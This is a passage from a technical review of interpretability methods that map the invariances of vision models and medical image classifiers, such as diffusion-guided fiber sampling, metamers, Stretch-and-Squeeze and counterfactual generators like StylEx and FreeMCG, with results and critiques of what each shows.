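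x_t* = x_t + γ_t u_t

x_{t−1} = DenoisingStep(x_t*).

This procedure is nonlinear diffusion trajectory matching, an existing guidance technique, with the fiber loss as its objective. Rousselot and colleagues found that κ_t = 0.0001 and τ_t = 0 worked well in most settings. Setting τ_t to zero removes the third term, so the image stays natural mainly because of the denoising steps.

The estimate x̂₀ is an average, so it is blurry when much noise remains. Forcing a blurry image to match the representation of a sharp photograph produced ImageNet samples with unnaturally strong colors and textures. Blurring the target in the same way solved this. The method adds noise to the original photograph to get x′_t, estimates a clean image from it, and replaces h in the loss with φ(x̂₀(x′_t)). The two estimates then contain a similar amount of detail early in the process.

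With this change, the method uses the original photograph at every step, not only h. A blurred copy might contain information about the photograph that φ(x) leaves out. To check, the researchers gave 5,000 handwritten digits the same background color and sampled from their fibers with a subject model that ignores background color. The samples did not favor the original color. For ImageNet, they only compared by eye the variety of their samples with that of Bordes and colleagues' samples. Any leaked information would make the samples more like the original, so it would tend to hide invariances rather than create false ones.

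### Closeness to the fiber and the right distribution on it

Rousselot and colleagues judge a sampler by its fidelity, meaning that its samples have a low fiber loss, and its consistency, meaning that they appear with the probabilities given by p(x̃ | h). Nobody knows these probabilities for ordinary photographs, so the team built a test in which they are known.

The researchers colored MNIST digits by drawing a random background value c for each of the red, green and blue channels and giving the digit the value (c + 0.5) mod 1. If the background is 0.7, for example, the digit is 0.2. The subject model removes the colors and encodes the resulting black-and-white digit almost without loss. It gives the same output for every background color, as long as the digit's color follows the rule. If the digit were 0.3 instead of 0.2, its brightness after decoloring would be 0.8 instead of 1, and the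 fiber loss would rise. The natural images on each fiber therefore differ only in three numbers, one background value per channel. To measure consistency, the researchers computed the KL divergence between the samples' background colors and the true distribution.

Among the generators trained on h, diffusion and flow-matching models had the most accurate color distributions. On their own, all of these generators had similar fiber losses. Adding the fiber loss to the training of the faster generators reduced it, but often made the color distribution less accurate. When this term had a large weight, generators designed for low-dimensional surfaces performed better than the others.

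When the pretrained model had learned from digits that followed the color rule, guidance achieved a much lower fiber loss than the trained generators, and its color distribution was only slightly worse than that of the best ones. The color distribution became less accurate when the model had learned from digits whose foreground and background colors were independent. Such a model's typical images break the rule, and guidance may fix them by changing the background as well as the digit. The samples reach the fiber, but some background colors become too common.

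Outside this test, the generator was almost always trained on a different mixture of images than the one the researcher has in mind. Guided samples are therefore better evidence that a kind of image exists on a fiber than of how common it is there.

The samples also lie only near the fiber. The table compares their average fiber loss with that of the nearest real image in the dataset. Because the fiber loss is a squared distance, the last column gives the square root of the ratio of the two losses.

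| Subject model | Images | Samples | Nearest real image | Ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | ImageNet | 273 | 1,225 | 47% |
| DINOv2 | Cue conflict | 487 | 1,069 | 67% |
| ResNet-50 | Cue conflict | 38.1 | 74.9 | 71% |
| BiomedClip classifier | Chest X-rays | 4.9 | 23.3 | 46% |
| ConvNeXt classifier | Chest X-rays | 1.2 | 10.9 | 33% |
| Qwen-2B vision encoder | Chest X-rays | 5.5 | 17.8 | 56% |

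The samples are closer to the target than any real image is, so they provide information that searching the dataset would not. But their distance from the target is still between a third and nearly three quarters of the nearest real image's distance. A property that changes the representation by less than the samples' distance could therefore vary across them even though φ encodes it.

A low fiber loss can also be misleading. Rousselot and colleagues took a sample with slightly wrong colors and reduced its fiber loss further by gradient descent on the pixels. The loss fell because of small changes to individual pixels, much like those of an adversarial attack, rather than because the colors improved. Gradient descent on an autoencoder's latent code did correct the colors. Guidance also follows gradients through φ. The denoising steps should remove most such pixel patterns, but the last steps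 remove very little. A researcher could test for these patterns by adding a little noise to the finished samples and checking whether the fiber loss rises much more than it does for real photographs.

The method's main advantage is that it needs no training. The researchers estimate that, on one graphics processor, a conditional diffusion model for ImageNet takes about 14,000 minutes to train and 0.3 minutes to generate each sample, while guidance takes 1.8 minutes per sample. Training therefore saves time only after more than 9,000 samples.

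### Shape and texture

The first large test used DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer. The samples from its fibers kept the orientation of the image and the position of the main object, which agrees with the finding that self-supervised backbones are not fully invariant to the alterations used in training. (The team also sampled the fibers of Inception, a network that researchers use to score generated images, where the same kind of invariance can hide a generator's mistakes.)

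They then used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They sampled from the fibers of DINOv2 and of a ResNet-50's final pooling layer for these images. A separate ConvNeXt classifier labeled both the originals and the samples. It gave the shape label for 25% of the originals and 35% of the DINOv2 samples.

DINOv2 therefore seems to encode the shape strongly enough for the diffusion model to draw the corresponding object, sometimes with a more natural texture, which makes it easier for the texture-biased ConvNeXt to recognize. The diffusion model learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs, in which shape and texture agree, so when they conflict it tends to draw an object that matches one or the other. Its bias toward shape or texture may have influenced the 35%. The comparison between DINOv2 and ResNet-50 is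 more reliable, because the same diffusion model produced both sets of samples.

The ResNet-50 result conflicts with an earlier one from Rombach and colleagues, who also sampled from the last layer before the class scores of a standard ResNet-50. Pictures of pure texture produced recognizable images of the matching class, whereas photographs with altered textures produced unrecognizable ones, which suggests that the layer had kept texture and lost shape. When they used a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, the samples followed the shape, even for sketches. Rousselot and colleagues find that the standard network's final pooling layer still contains the shape, and that the texture bias appears only when the last layer turns the representation into class scores.

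The difference may come from the samplers. The invertible network was trained on representations of natural photographs, and altered textures could have produced representations unlike those in its training data. If so, its unrecognizable samples would reflect its own limits rather than a loss of shape information in ResNet-50. Guidance uses no learned interpretation of h, so its result is somewhat more convincing, although its samples for these images were still fairly far from the fiber.

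### Two classifiers of chest X-rays

Rousselot and colleagues also compared two classifiers that detect five conditions in chest X-rays. The first adds a small trained network to BiomedClip, a pretrained medical image model, and had an average AUROC of 0.69. The second is a ConvNeXt trained entirely on X-rays, and its average was 0.85. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

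The team selected X-rays that both classifiers labeled correctly. For each classifier, they sampled from the X-ray's fiber, the set of all images that receive the same five scores from that classifier, and gave the samples to the other classifier. The example samples matched the original probabilities to within a total of 1 percentage point, but the other classifier's answer often changed. Since the samples change one classifier's output and not the other's, at least one of the two is ignoring something relevant or responding to something irrelevant.

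To find out which, the researchers looked at X-rays of normal-sized hearts that the other classifier labeled "enlarged" after sampling. They judged that the ConvNeXt had detected some important changes in the BiomedClip samples, but that most of the changes the BiomedClip classifier flagged in the ConvNeXt samples were unclear. This suggests that the weaker classifier is insensitive to some real signs of an enlarged heart. Radiologists would need to read the samples without knowing where they came from to confirm this. The images also don't show how common the problem is, because they came from a search for contradictory cases.

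As a control, the team trained two ConvNeXt classifiers in the same way, and they tended to agree on each other's samples. General damage to the images therefore probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The control does less to rule out adversarial pixel patterns, because a pattern that affects one network often affects another with the same architecture and training.

### A heart on the wrong side

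In situs inversus, a rare condition, the organs are mirrored and the heart is on the right side of the body. Mayer and colleagues reported in 2025 that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, describe X-rays of this condition as if the anatomy were normal. The fault could lie in the language model, which might not use the information it receives, or in the vision encoder, whose output might not include the heart's position. Rousselot and colleagues sampled from the fiber of an X-ray with a right-sided heart, using the vision encoder of Qwen-2B, a small vision-language model. All the samples they show have the heart on the left. They conclude that the encoder represents the heart's position weakly or not at all.

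A generator that favors common anatomy could produce the same pictures. The researchers had trained their own small diffusion model of X-rays, which may have seen very few right-sided hearts or none. Even a perfect sampler would favor the common anatomy. Suppose one X-ray in 10,000 shows a right-sided heart, and the representation of such an X-ray is 100 times as likely to fall within the tolerance around h as that of an X-ray showing a left-sided heart. The odds are still about 100 to 1 in favor of the left, so about 99% of the samples would show a left-sided heart even though the encoder encodes the side.

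The researchers also say they selected the displayed samples but don't say how, so the pictures don't show what share of the samples had the heart on the left.

However, neither the generator's bias nor the selection can make the representations match. The samples' fiber loss was similar to the 5.5 that the method reached for X-rays with normal anatomy, and far below the 17.8 of the nearest real X-ray. Unless adversarial pixel patterns caused the low loss, the encoder gives similar representations to some X-rays with hearts on opposite sides.

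It remains unclear whether they are similar enough. The comparison with normal anatomy shows that the sampler worked equally well in both cases, but not that a fiber loss of 5.5 is smaller than the difference the heart's side makes to the encoder's output. If moving the heart to the other side typically changed the squared distance by 3, the encoder could represent its side reliably and the samples would still look as they do. To settle this, the researchers would need to measure the distance between pairs of X-rays that differ only in the side of the heart, or train a simple classifier to predict the side from the encoder's output.

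They could also change p(x̃) by training the diffusion model on X-rays and an equal number of mirrored copies, which would make hearts on the left and right equally common. In the example above, about 99% of the samples would then have the heart on the right, compared with about half for an encoder that was completely invariant to the side.

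## Searching for the largest changes a unit tolerates

Samplers favor common images, so a researcher who samples the fiber of a cup may never see how dark the picture can get before the network's response changes. A search can map the edge of an invariance directly by starting from a reference image and looking for the image least like it that still produces the same response.

Such a search usually matches only the activation of one unit, for example the output that scores "cup", whereas a sampler matches a whole representation. Many more images share that one value than share all 2,048 values of a representation, so a unit can tolerate changes that clearly alter the representation it reads from.

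### Diverse images that excite the same unit

Researchers often visualize a unit by searching for the image that excites it most. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) uses an example from neuroscience to show how this can mislead. Complex cells in the visual cortex respond to stripes of a certain orientation and width, wherever they fall. In one model of such a cell, every position produces more than 80% of the maximum response, but one position is slightly better than the rest. A search for the maximum tends to return that position repeatedly, as it would for a cell that responds only to stripes there.

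Their method searches for several images at once. Starting from noise, it uses gradient ascent to maximize

Σ y(xᵢ) + α Σ ln P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where y is the unit's activation, P(xᵢ) is the probability of image xᵢ under a generative model, and d is the distance between two images' representations in the preceding layer. The minimum runs over all pairs of images. The generative model is PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from those before it and can therefore calculate the probability of any image patch. It doesn't draw the images in this method, but penalizes those that look unnatural.

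The minimum distance works better than the average because the average can be high even when some images are duplicates. Suppose the stripe patterns lie on a circle, and the search places three images at one point and three at the opposite point. These six images show only two patterns, and their minimum distance is zero, but their average squared distance equals that of six evenly spaced images.

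A larger λ produces more varied images but weaker activation. For each unit, Cadena and colleagues used the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90% of the maximum, or 80% for the model of a complex cell. In one layer of VGG-19, this made the minimum distance between images 2 to 100 times larger than in a search that did not reward variety. Units in a copy of the network with random weights tolerated much less variety, so the invariance came mainly from training.

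Some VGG-19 units responded to a texture, such as a grid, wherever its lines fell. Others responded only to a shape in a particular place, but tolerated small deformations and changes in color. ResNet-50 had almost no units of the first kind in the layers tested, although it was about as accurate. Two networks can therefore reach similar accuracy with different invariances in their early layers.

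### Metamers, which need no generator

Model metamers are different images that produce nearly the same activations at some layer of a network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them by starting from noise and changing the pixels to minimize

‖A − A′‖/‖A‖,

where A and A′ are the layer's activations for a photograph and for the changing image. This resembles Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions without the smoothness penalty. Feather and colleagues left out any natural-image prior on purpose, because a prior can make an image recognizable even if the network has not kept the information that people need to recognize it.

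The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than the activations of randomly paired images match each other, and if the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label. People then assigned the metamers to one of 16 categories. For all ten standard networks in the main experiments, recognition fell as the researchers matched later layers. It was close to chance at the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. Self-supervised networks gave similar results.

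An unrecognizable metamer proves that the network has invariances that people lack. It doesn't show that the network confuses any two natural images, because the search can end at an image that isn't natural. Adversarial training made metamers from late layers significantly more recognizable, though still less so than photographs, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search also made a standard network's metamers more recognizable, but by less than adversarial training did.

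Pixel robustness alone doesn't explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness and metamer recognition were not significantly correlated. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. The one that smoothed its signals before downsampling had much more recognizable metamers than the one whose first stage imitated the visual cortex.

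Other networks also failed to recognize most metamers from late layers of a standard ResNet50, and the ones they did recognize tended to be those that people recognized. Many of the invariances are therefore specific to one network rather than to the task of recognizing objects.

### How Stretch-and-Squeeze works

Cadena and colleagues' method and metamers both require gradients through the subject model. Researchers cannot read gradients from a neuron, so they usually fit a network to its recorded responses and search that network instead. The accuracy of the fit then limits the accuracy of the search. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method that only needs to measure responses.

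Stretch-and-Squeeze starts with a reference image, usually one that excites the target unit as strongly as possible. An earlier evolutionary search called XDREAM finds this image in 500 rounds. The method then draws 50 random codes of 4,096 numbers each, and a pretrained generator turns them into images. Tausani and colleagues chose a generator from 2016 because newer GANs and diffusion models tend to add photorealistic details that units in early and middle layers are unlikely to encode.

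The subject model processes the 50 images, and each image x receives two losses:

L_stretch = −‖a_κ(x) − a_κ(x_ref)‖

L_squeeze = |a_u(x) − a_u(x_ref)|.

Here a_κ is the list of activations in a chosen layer κ, a_u is the activation of the target unit in a later layer, and x_ref is the reference image. If κ = 0, a_κ is the image's pixels. Minimizing L_stretch moves the image away from the reference at layer κ, while minimizing L_squeeze keeps the unit's activation the same.

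The two goals conflict, and adding the losses would require the researcher to choose a weight such as λ. Pareto ranking avoids this. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on both losses and better on at least one. Suppose image A is at distance 250 from the reference with an activation gap of 5, B is at distance 200 with a gap of 2, and C is at distance 180 with a gap of 4. B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, so A and B form the leading front, followed by C. Within a front, the method ranks images by their activation gap, smallest first, which gives the order B, A, C. Favoring a small gap is also a choice, which Tausani and colleagues made because the searches had difficulty reaching the reference's activation.

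An optimizer called CMA-ES then uses the best 30% of the codes to update the normal distribution from which it draws the next 50. It needs only the ranking of the codes, so the subject model can be a network whose responses are all we can observe, or in principle a neuron. A full run of 500 rounds tests 25,000 images and takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. To imitate a brain recording, Tausani and colleagues stretched a middle layer while measuring only 100 of its 200,704 units, and the resulting images were similar to those they got by measuring the whole layer. The researchers have not yet tested the method on a living brain.

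A run ends early if at least 90% of the current images excite the unit as much as whichever of about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs excites it most. This rule does not depend on distance, so a run can stop while the images could still move further from the reference. The distances found are therefore lower limits on the largest distance the unit tolerates.

### Stretching the pixels

The main test used 77 output units of a robust ResNet50, with ten searches per unit. The resulting images had a mean pixel distance of 271 from their references, and the unit's activation was 34% lower on average, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across units. When the researchers reversed the two objectives to make adversarial images, changes with a mean distance of only 72 reduced the activation by 111%, to below zero, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size.

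Both objectives were necessary. When the search only preserved the activation, the images stayed about as far from the reference as the random starting images. When it only increased the distance, the unit's activation stayed near its low starting level.

A distance of 271 is very large. Two ImageNet photographs of the same category are about 142 apart on average, and the largest possible distance, between an all-black image and an all-white one, is 388. At a distance of 271, at least 30% of the pixel values must have changed by more than half of their range, and therefore moved from the bright half to the dark half or the reverse.

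Tausani and colleagues also rotated, shifted and scaled the reference images. The images from their search were further from the references in pixel distance than any of these copies, yet lowered the activation much less than the most extreme copies. However, shifting or rotating an image mostly moves its existing pixel values around, while the search can turn bright areas dark, which increases pixel distance very efficiently. The comparison shows that the units tolerate some very large changes in brightness better than extreme rotations, shifts or scalings, but not that a person would consider the tolerated changes larger.

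### Whether a 34% drop counts as invariance

Approximate invariance requires a limit on how far a unit's response may drop, and Stretch-and-Squeeze doesn't set one. Its searches ended at a mean drop of 34%, with a standard deviation of 11 points across the 77 units. Cadena and colleagues allowed a drop of 10%, also measured from an image optimized to excite the unit. Few if any of the units would meet that limit.

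The reference makes this standard hard to meet, because it excites the unit more than any photograph does. When pixel searches on the robust network used all 500 rounds without meeting the stopping rule, the final images averaged 85% of the activation of the best ImageNet photograph. If that is about a third below the reference, the reference is at roughly 130% of the best photograph's activation. Most of the images found were in the top 0.1% of activations for ImageNet photographs. That is about as many photographs as one class contains, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes of similar size. The unit for "cup" therefore responds to these images about as strongly as it does to photographs of cups. When Tausani and colleagues used photographs as references, the search found distant images that preserved the activation much better.

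A percentage is also a poor way to describe a change in a raw class score. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, but it turns a 33% drop (from 30 to 20) into a 25% drop (from 40 to 30). The label depends on whether "cup" still has the highest score, and the search does not constrain the other 999 scores.

The 34% result is better described as a continued strong response than as invariance. The existing method could give a stricter answer, because each final Pareto front contains the furthest images found at different levels of activation. Tausani and colleagues analyzed only one image from each front, but they could instead report the distance reached at drops in activation of 5%, 10% or 20%, which would let readers choose the tolerance.

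### Stretching deeper layers

Stretching different layers reveals different invariances. In the robust ResNet50, stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, and sometimes the object's size. Stretching a middle layer mostly changed texture and color, and stretching a late layer tended to change the viewpoint or add more copies of the object. A standard ResNet50 showed the same pattern, but its images were harder to interpret.

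These descriptions come from looking at the images. For a more objective check, the team trained a simple classifier to tell from an image's pixels which of the three layers the search had stretched. It was more than 80% accurate for the robust network and nearly perfect for the standard one, compared with 33% for guessing. This confirms that the three sets of images differ, but it doesn't confirm that brightness, texture and pose are the right names for the differences.

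The team also estimated the dimension of each set for one chickadee-detecting unit, using 500 images per layer. PCA needed 230 to 340 directions to explain 95% of the variance, while a method that allows for curvature gave estimates between 10 and 30. Both methods describe only the far edge of what the unit tolerates, where the searches end. The full set of changes it tolerates is much larger, because fixing one activation generally leaves 4,095 of the code's 4,096 dimensions free.

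### Whether people and other networks recognize the images

If a network's invariances resemble those of people, people should still recognize the object after changes the network tolerates. Tausani and colleagues tested this by stretching photographs from 12 ImageNet categories at three layers of the standard and the robust ResNet50. Twenty-five people saw each image for 50 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and chose one of the 12 categories.

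People recognized the robust network's images more often overall, but the two networks showed opposite trends. For the robust network, recognition was best when the search maximized change in the pixels, worse for the middle layer and worst for the late layer. For the standard network, recognition was best for the late layer and did not differ significantly between the pixels and the middle layer. The gap between the networks therefore narrowed with depth. Testing the images that excite a unit most would not have revealed this, because people recognized the robust network's versions about as well as photographs.

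The researchers also tested six standard and six robust networks on the images and on metamers of the same photographs. The table shows how often the robust networks classified them correctly (chance is 8%). The columns show which layer the researchers matched to make the metamers or stretched in Stretch-and-Squeeze.

| Images | Source network | Pixels | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
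| Metamers | Standard | 98.9% | 88.3% | 12.1% |
| Metamers | Robust | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze | Standard | 22.4% | 25.6% | 63.6% |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze | Robust | 93.6% | 85.7% | 88.8% |

The methods' definitions explain part of the contrast between them. An image that matches a photograph's pixels is a copy, so everyone recognizes it, while stretching the pixels makes the image as unlike the photograph as possible. The results for the standard network's late layers are more surprising. Metamers closely match the photograph's representation in these layers but are almost unrecognizable, while stretched images are far from that representation and much easier to recognize. The generator probably explains some of this difference, since it favors natural-looking images and metamers are made without it.

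Recognition of the robust network's images declines less consistently with depth than the results with people suggest. When robust networks were the observers, recognition fell between the pixels and the middle layer but did not fall further. Standard networks recognized 84%, 72% and 72% of the robust network's images at the pixels, middle layer and late layer, compared with 40%, 48% and 78% of the standard network's images. For these observers, the robust network's advantage had disappeared by the late layer.

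Differences in how far the images moved don't explain the trends in how recognizable they were. Relative to the usual distance between photographs of the same category, the standard network's images moved furthest at the late layer, where they were easiest to recognize. The robust network's images moved least at the late layer, where they were hardest to recognize.

Differences in activation might explain part of the standard network's trend. In the searches that started from optimized reference images, 87% of the standard network's pixel runs failed to meet the stopping rule within 500 rounds, compared with 6% of its late-layer runs. If the same happened with photographs as references, the pixel images may have been harder to recognize partly because they excited the "cup" unit less. Activation differences can't explain the robust network's trend, because its searches also met the rule more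 often at deeper layers, while people recognized the images less often. Comparing images with equal activation would separate the effect of activation from the effect of the layer.

The decline may also depend on the type of adversarial training. The robust network was trained to resist pixel changes with a limited total length. Tausani and colleagues also tested a ResNet50 trained to resist changes with a limit on how much each pixel could change. Other networks trained in that second way recognized the ResNet50's images equally well or better as the stretched layer became deeper. The test didn't include people, so it doesn't show whether the ResNet50's deeper invariances are more like human ones.

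Vision transformers, which combine information from across the whole image even in early layers, gave a different pattern. The two tested were a model trained on ImageNet labels and CLIP's image encoder. Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and produced images that other networks recognized poorly. Stretching the middle layers and stretching the late layers produced similar images, which were easier to recognize, without the shift from texture to pose seen in ResNet50. CLIP's images were slightly easier to recognize throughout. The progression from brightness to texture to pose may therefore be specific to convolutional networks, although two transformers are too few to establish that.

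## Generated changes that alter the classifier's decision

Stretch-and-Squeeze finds changes that a unit tolerates. A researcher can also look for invariances by finding the changes that alter the decision and seeing which ones remain. Suppose a generator can vary the lighting, the table, the width of the cup and the size of its handle one at a time. The researcher applies each variation to many photographs, records how much the score for "cup" changes, and ranks the variations by their effect. The classifier is sensitive to the variations at the top of the list, and those at the bottom are candidates for invariances.

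The combined Jacobian gives a similar ranking for very small steps, and the smallest latent step that changes the decision reveals one weak point per image. Larger changes that people can name, such as "bigger handle", are easier to judge because a person can decide whether a cup classifier should respond to them. If such a change alters the decision, the edited picture is a counterfactual image. Researchers usually make counterfactual images to explain decisions, so they describe in detail the changes that affect the classifier most and say little about those that affect it least.

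### What a low rank can hide

An attribute can rank low even though the classifier uses it. Suppose one latent coordinate both widens the cup and enlarges its handle. If widening lowers the raw score for "cup" by 2 and the bigger handle raises it by 2, the coordinate has no effect and ranks last, even though the classifier responds to both attributes. Conversely, a coordinate that enlarges the handle and brightens the picture may rank high, which makes brightness look important even if the classifier ignores it. This second mistake is easier to catch because researchers look closely at the changes with the largest effects.

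An attribute also ranks low if the generator hardly varies it, or if it matters only in combination with others. Both problems appear in the results of StylEx, an early method for ranking attributes.

### Training a generator together with the classifier

Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) introduced StylEx in *Explaining in Style*. It uses StyleGAN2, a GAN whose StyleSpace coordinates tend to control separate attributes. An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns without any information about the classifier, so it may leave out small details on which the classifier depends. StylEx adds an encoder E and gives the generator both the code E(x) and the classifier's output C(x) for a photograph x. Training penalizes visible differences between x and its reconstruction x′, and it also penalizes

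D_KL[C(x′)‖C(x)],

the KL divergence between the classifier's outputs for the two images. The generator therefore has to reproduce the details that affect the classifier.

The AttFind procedure then ranks the coordinates. For a class y, it takes images that the classifier assigns to other classes, moves each coordinate up and down, and averages the change in y's raw score. It skips coordinates that raise the average score in both directions and selects the coordinate and direction with the largest increase. It then removes the images whose scores rose by more than a set threshold and repeats the process on the rest.

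Removing images makes AttFind's list more varied, but its order then does not reflect importance across the whole dataset. Suppose changing the ears strongly affects the classifier's output on 60 of 100 cat images, and changing the muzzle affects the same 60 slightly less. AttFind selects the ears, removes those 60 images, and then finds that the muzzle has no effect on the other 40. The averages from the first round, which include all 100 images, are therefore better for finding what the classifier ignores.

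For each classifier, Lang and colleagues tested on 1,000 random images whether changing up to ten coordinates could alter its decision. They compared StylEx with two alternatives whose generators were trained without the classifier. One selected the coordinates whose values differed most between classes, and the other used AttFind.

| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind, ordinary generator | Coordinates that differ between classes |
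|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Age of a face | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Gender of a face | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

The retinal result shows how a generator can make a classifier appear invariant when it is not. Without information from the classifier, the generator produced only healthy retinas, and nothing it could vary changed the decision. A researcher who had only that generator might conclude that the classifier was invariant to all natural variation, even though the generator had never produced images with signs of disease.

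Attributes ranked below the top ten can still affect the decision. For the cat and dog classifier, altering ten coordinates changed the decision for only 25% of images, while altering 40 changed it for 94%. In one example with a sick leaf, three coordinates each had a small effect and would have looked unimportant if tested alone, but changing all three together made the classifier label the leaf healthy.

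This test confirms that the edits alter the classifier's decision, which is one part of faithfulness, but not that the visible attribute is the cause. StylEx trains its generator to produce images that receive particular scores from one classifier, so the generator could learn to add faint patterns that change the score along with the visible change. A stronger test would make the same visible change without the generator, for example by photographing people with and without glasses.

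In a user study, participants saw two animations of one attribute and had to pick another animation of the same attribute from two options, so guessing would give 50%. They were right 96% of the time for the gender classifier, 98% for age, 92% for leaves and 93% for cats and dogs. For coordinates chosen by how much they differed between classes, the figures were 78%, 85%, 91% and 65%, in the same order. In a second part, other participants described each change in one to four words, and everyone used the word "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier.

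The study shows that people can recognize the attributes and tell them apart, but it does not show that the classifier uses them. For leaves, people recognized both sets of attributes about equally well, but one set changed the classifier's decision for 91.2% of images and the other for 14.6%.

### Ranking directions in a diffusion model

In *DiffEx*, Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to diffusion models. They trained an encoder whose code, combined with the classifier's output, guides the denoising. As in StylEx, the training penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs for the original and reconstructed images.

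They then trained several small networks, each of which turns a code into a step of fixed length. The contrastive loss is lower when each network changes different images in similar ways and when its changes differ from those of the other networks. The ranking method, which resembles AttFind, shifts a sample of images along each direction and averages the change in the target class's probability. It then selects the strongest direction and removes the images that this direction sufficiently explains.

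For a classifier of male and female faces, one of the ten directions shortened the hair and another added makeup. Some of the others changed the faces without changing the class probabilities. These are candidate invariances, provided they change the images about as much as the other directions do.

The contrastive loss separates directions from each other, but it doesn't limit each one to a single attribute. One experiment used microscope images of breast cancer cells, some of them treated with the drug Latrunculin B. To make untreated cells look treated, the top direction removed the cytoplasm and all but one nucleus. The second removed most of the cytoplasm but kept some nuclei, and the third moved the nuclei closer together and dimmed the red channel. The first two directions both remove cytoplasm, so their ranks don't show how much the number of nuclei matters on its own. In another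 set of cell images, all the directions scattered the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside the cell, so there were no separate attributes to rank.

The classifiers were between 95% and 100% accurate on the reconstructed images. Bourou and colleagues take this as evidence that the images contain no adversarial patterns. But the training rewarded reconstructions that got the right output from the same classifier, so accuracy could be high with or without such patterns. Testing the images on an independently trained classifier would be a better check.

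The paper also compares DiffEx with GCD, another diffusion method, on faces. DiffEx did slightly better on a standard measure of realism (0.12 against 0.13, where lower is better) and preserved more of the original image (a similarity of 0.67 against 0.55), but GCD moved the classifier's output further. The comparison doesn't test which method describes the classifier more faithfully, and there was no user study.

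### Guiding an image toward another class

A researcher can also choose a target class and use the classifier's gradient to guide the change. Diffusion visual counterfactual explanations (DVCE), a method from 2022, adds noise to a photograph and removes it step by step, following the gradient toward the target class while limiting the distance from the original. An ordinary classifier's gradient tends to produce adversarial patterns, so on ImageNet DVCE needs a separate robust network. DVCE keeps the guidance close to that network's gradient, so it may fail to show attributes that the examined classifier uses but the robust network does not. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) set out to remove the need for a robust network.

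Kim, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, avoid both the second network and the need for gradients. Their method, FreeMCG, makes K slightly different versions of a photograph by adding noise and estimating the clean images. It runs the classifier on these neighbors and computes

g = (1/K) Σ (x_k − x̄)(f(x_k) − f̄)ᵀ(e_c − p),

where x_k is a neighbor, f(x_k) is its list of raw class scores, and the bars denote averages. The vector e_c has a 1 for the target class and 0 elsewhere, and p contains the current class probabilities. Each neighbor's difference from the average image receives a weight that depends on how far its scores move toward the target. Suppose the probabilities of four classes are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second class is the target. A neighbor that raises the second score by 1 and lowers the first by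 1, relative to the averages, has a weight of 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6.

For small changes, g is approximately C∇ ln p(c|x), the covariance matrix C of the neighbors multiplied by the gradient for the target class. Multiplying by C suppresses changes that never occur among the neighbors. In the earlier three-coordinate example, classifier A's score was 3x₁ + 4x₃, but natural images varied only in x₁ and x₂. If the neighbors vary in the same way, multiplying the score's gradient by C removes the third coordinate. The theorem assumes that the neighbors lie on a locally flat manifold. Estimates from very noisy images are blurry and satisfy this assumption only roughly. The 100 neighbors that Kim and colleagues use at each step can span at most 99 directions, so the method may miss natural changes.

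Covariance can also mix attributes that vary together. Suppose two numbers describe how small the heart looks and how clear the ribs look on a chest X-ray. Among the neighbors, each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If the classifier uses only heart size and its gradient is (1, 0), FreeMCG gives (1, 0.8), so the ribs become clearer although the classifier ignores them. If the gradient is (1, −0.8), the classifier does use rib clarity, but FreeMCG gives (0.36, 0) and the ribs stay the same. The lack of change in an attribute of a FreeMCG image is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is invariant to it.

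In one of the paper's medical examples, FreeMCG changed an X-ray from "enlarged heart" to "normal", and the heart became smaller and the ribs more distinct. Kim and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned to associate visible ribs with normal hearts. That is possible, but the ribs would also change if smaller hearts and clearer ribs tended to occur together among the neighbors. Changing the ribs but not the heart would distinguish the two explanations.

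For ImageNet, the team used a ResNet-50 and made one counterfactual image for each of the 1,000 classes. They compared FreeMCG with DVCE and LDCE, a diffusion method that also uses text prompts. People rated images on a five-point scale for change toward the target class, similarity to the original, and realism.

| Method | Decisions changed to target | Change | Similarity | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
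| DVCE | 85.8% | 2.38 | 3.26 | 2.77 |
| LDCE | 61.7% | 2.59 | 2.87 | 2.59 |
| FreeMCG | 51.5% | 3.74 | 3.52 | 3.13 |

People preferred FreeMCG on all three ratings, but nearly half of its images failed to produce the target decision. Kim and colleagues argue that a high rate of changed decisions can be misleading, since adversarial patterns also change decisions, and that FreeMCG's visible changes are informative even when the decision stays the same. That is a fair criticism of relying on the rate alone. But when an image looks more like the target class to a person and keeps its old label, the classifier may be insensitive to the visible change, or the change may be too small to cross the decision boundary.

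The researchers also ran DVCE without the robust network that normally prevents adversarial patterns, which probably lowered DVCE's ratings. They tried two settings for how strongly FreeMCG should preserve the original image and selected the more informative result, which could have favored FreeMCG if the rated images came from that selection. The ratings don't measure faithfulness, because people judged the images rather than the classifier's reasons for its decision.

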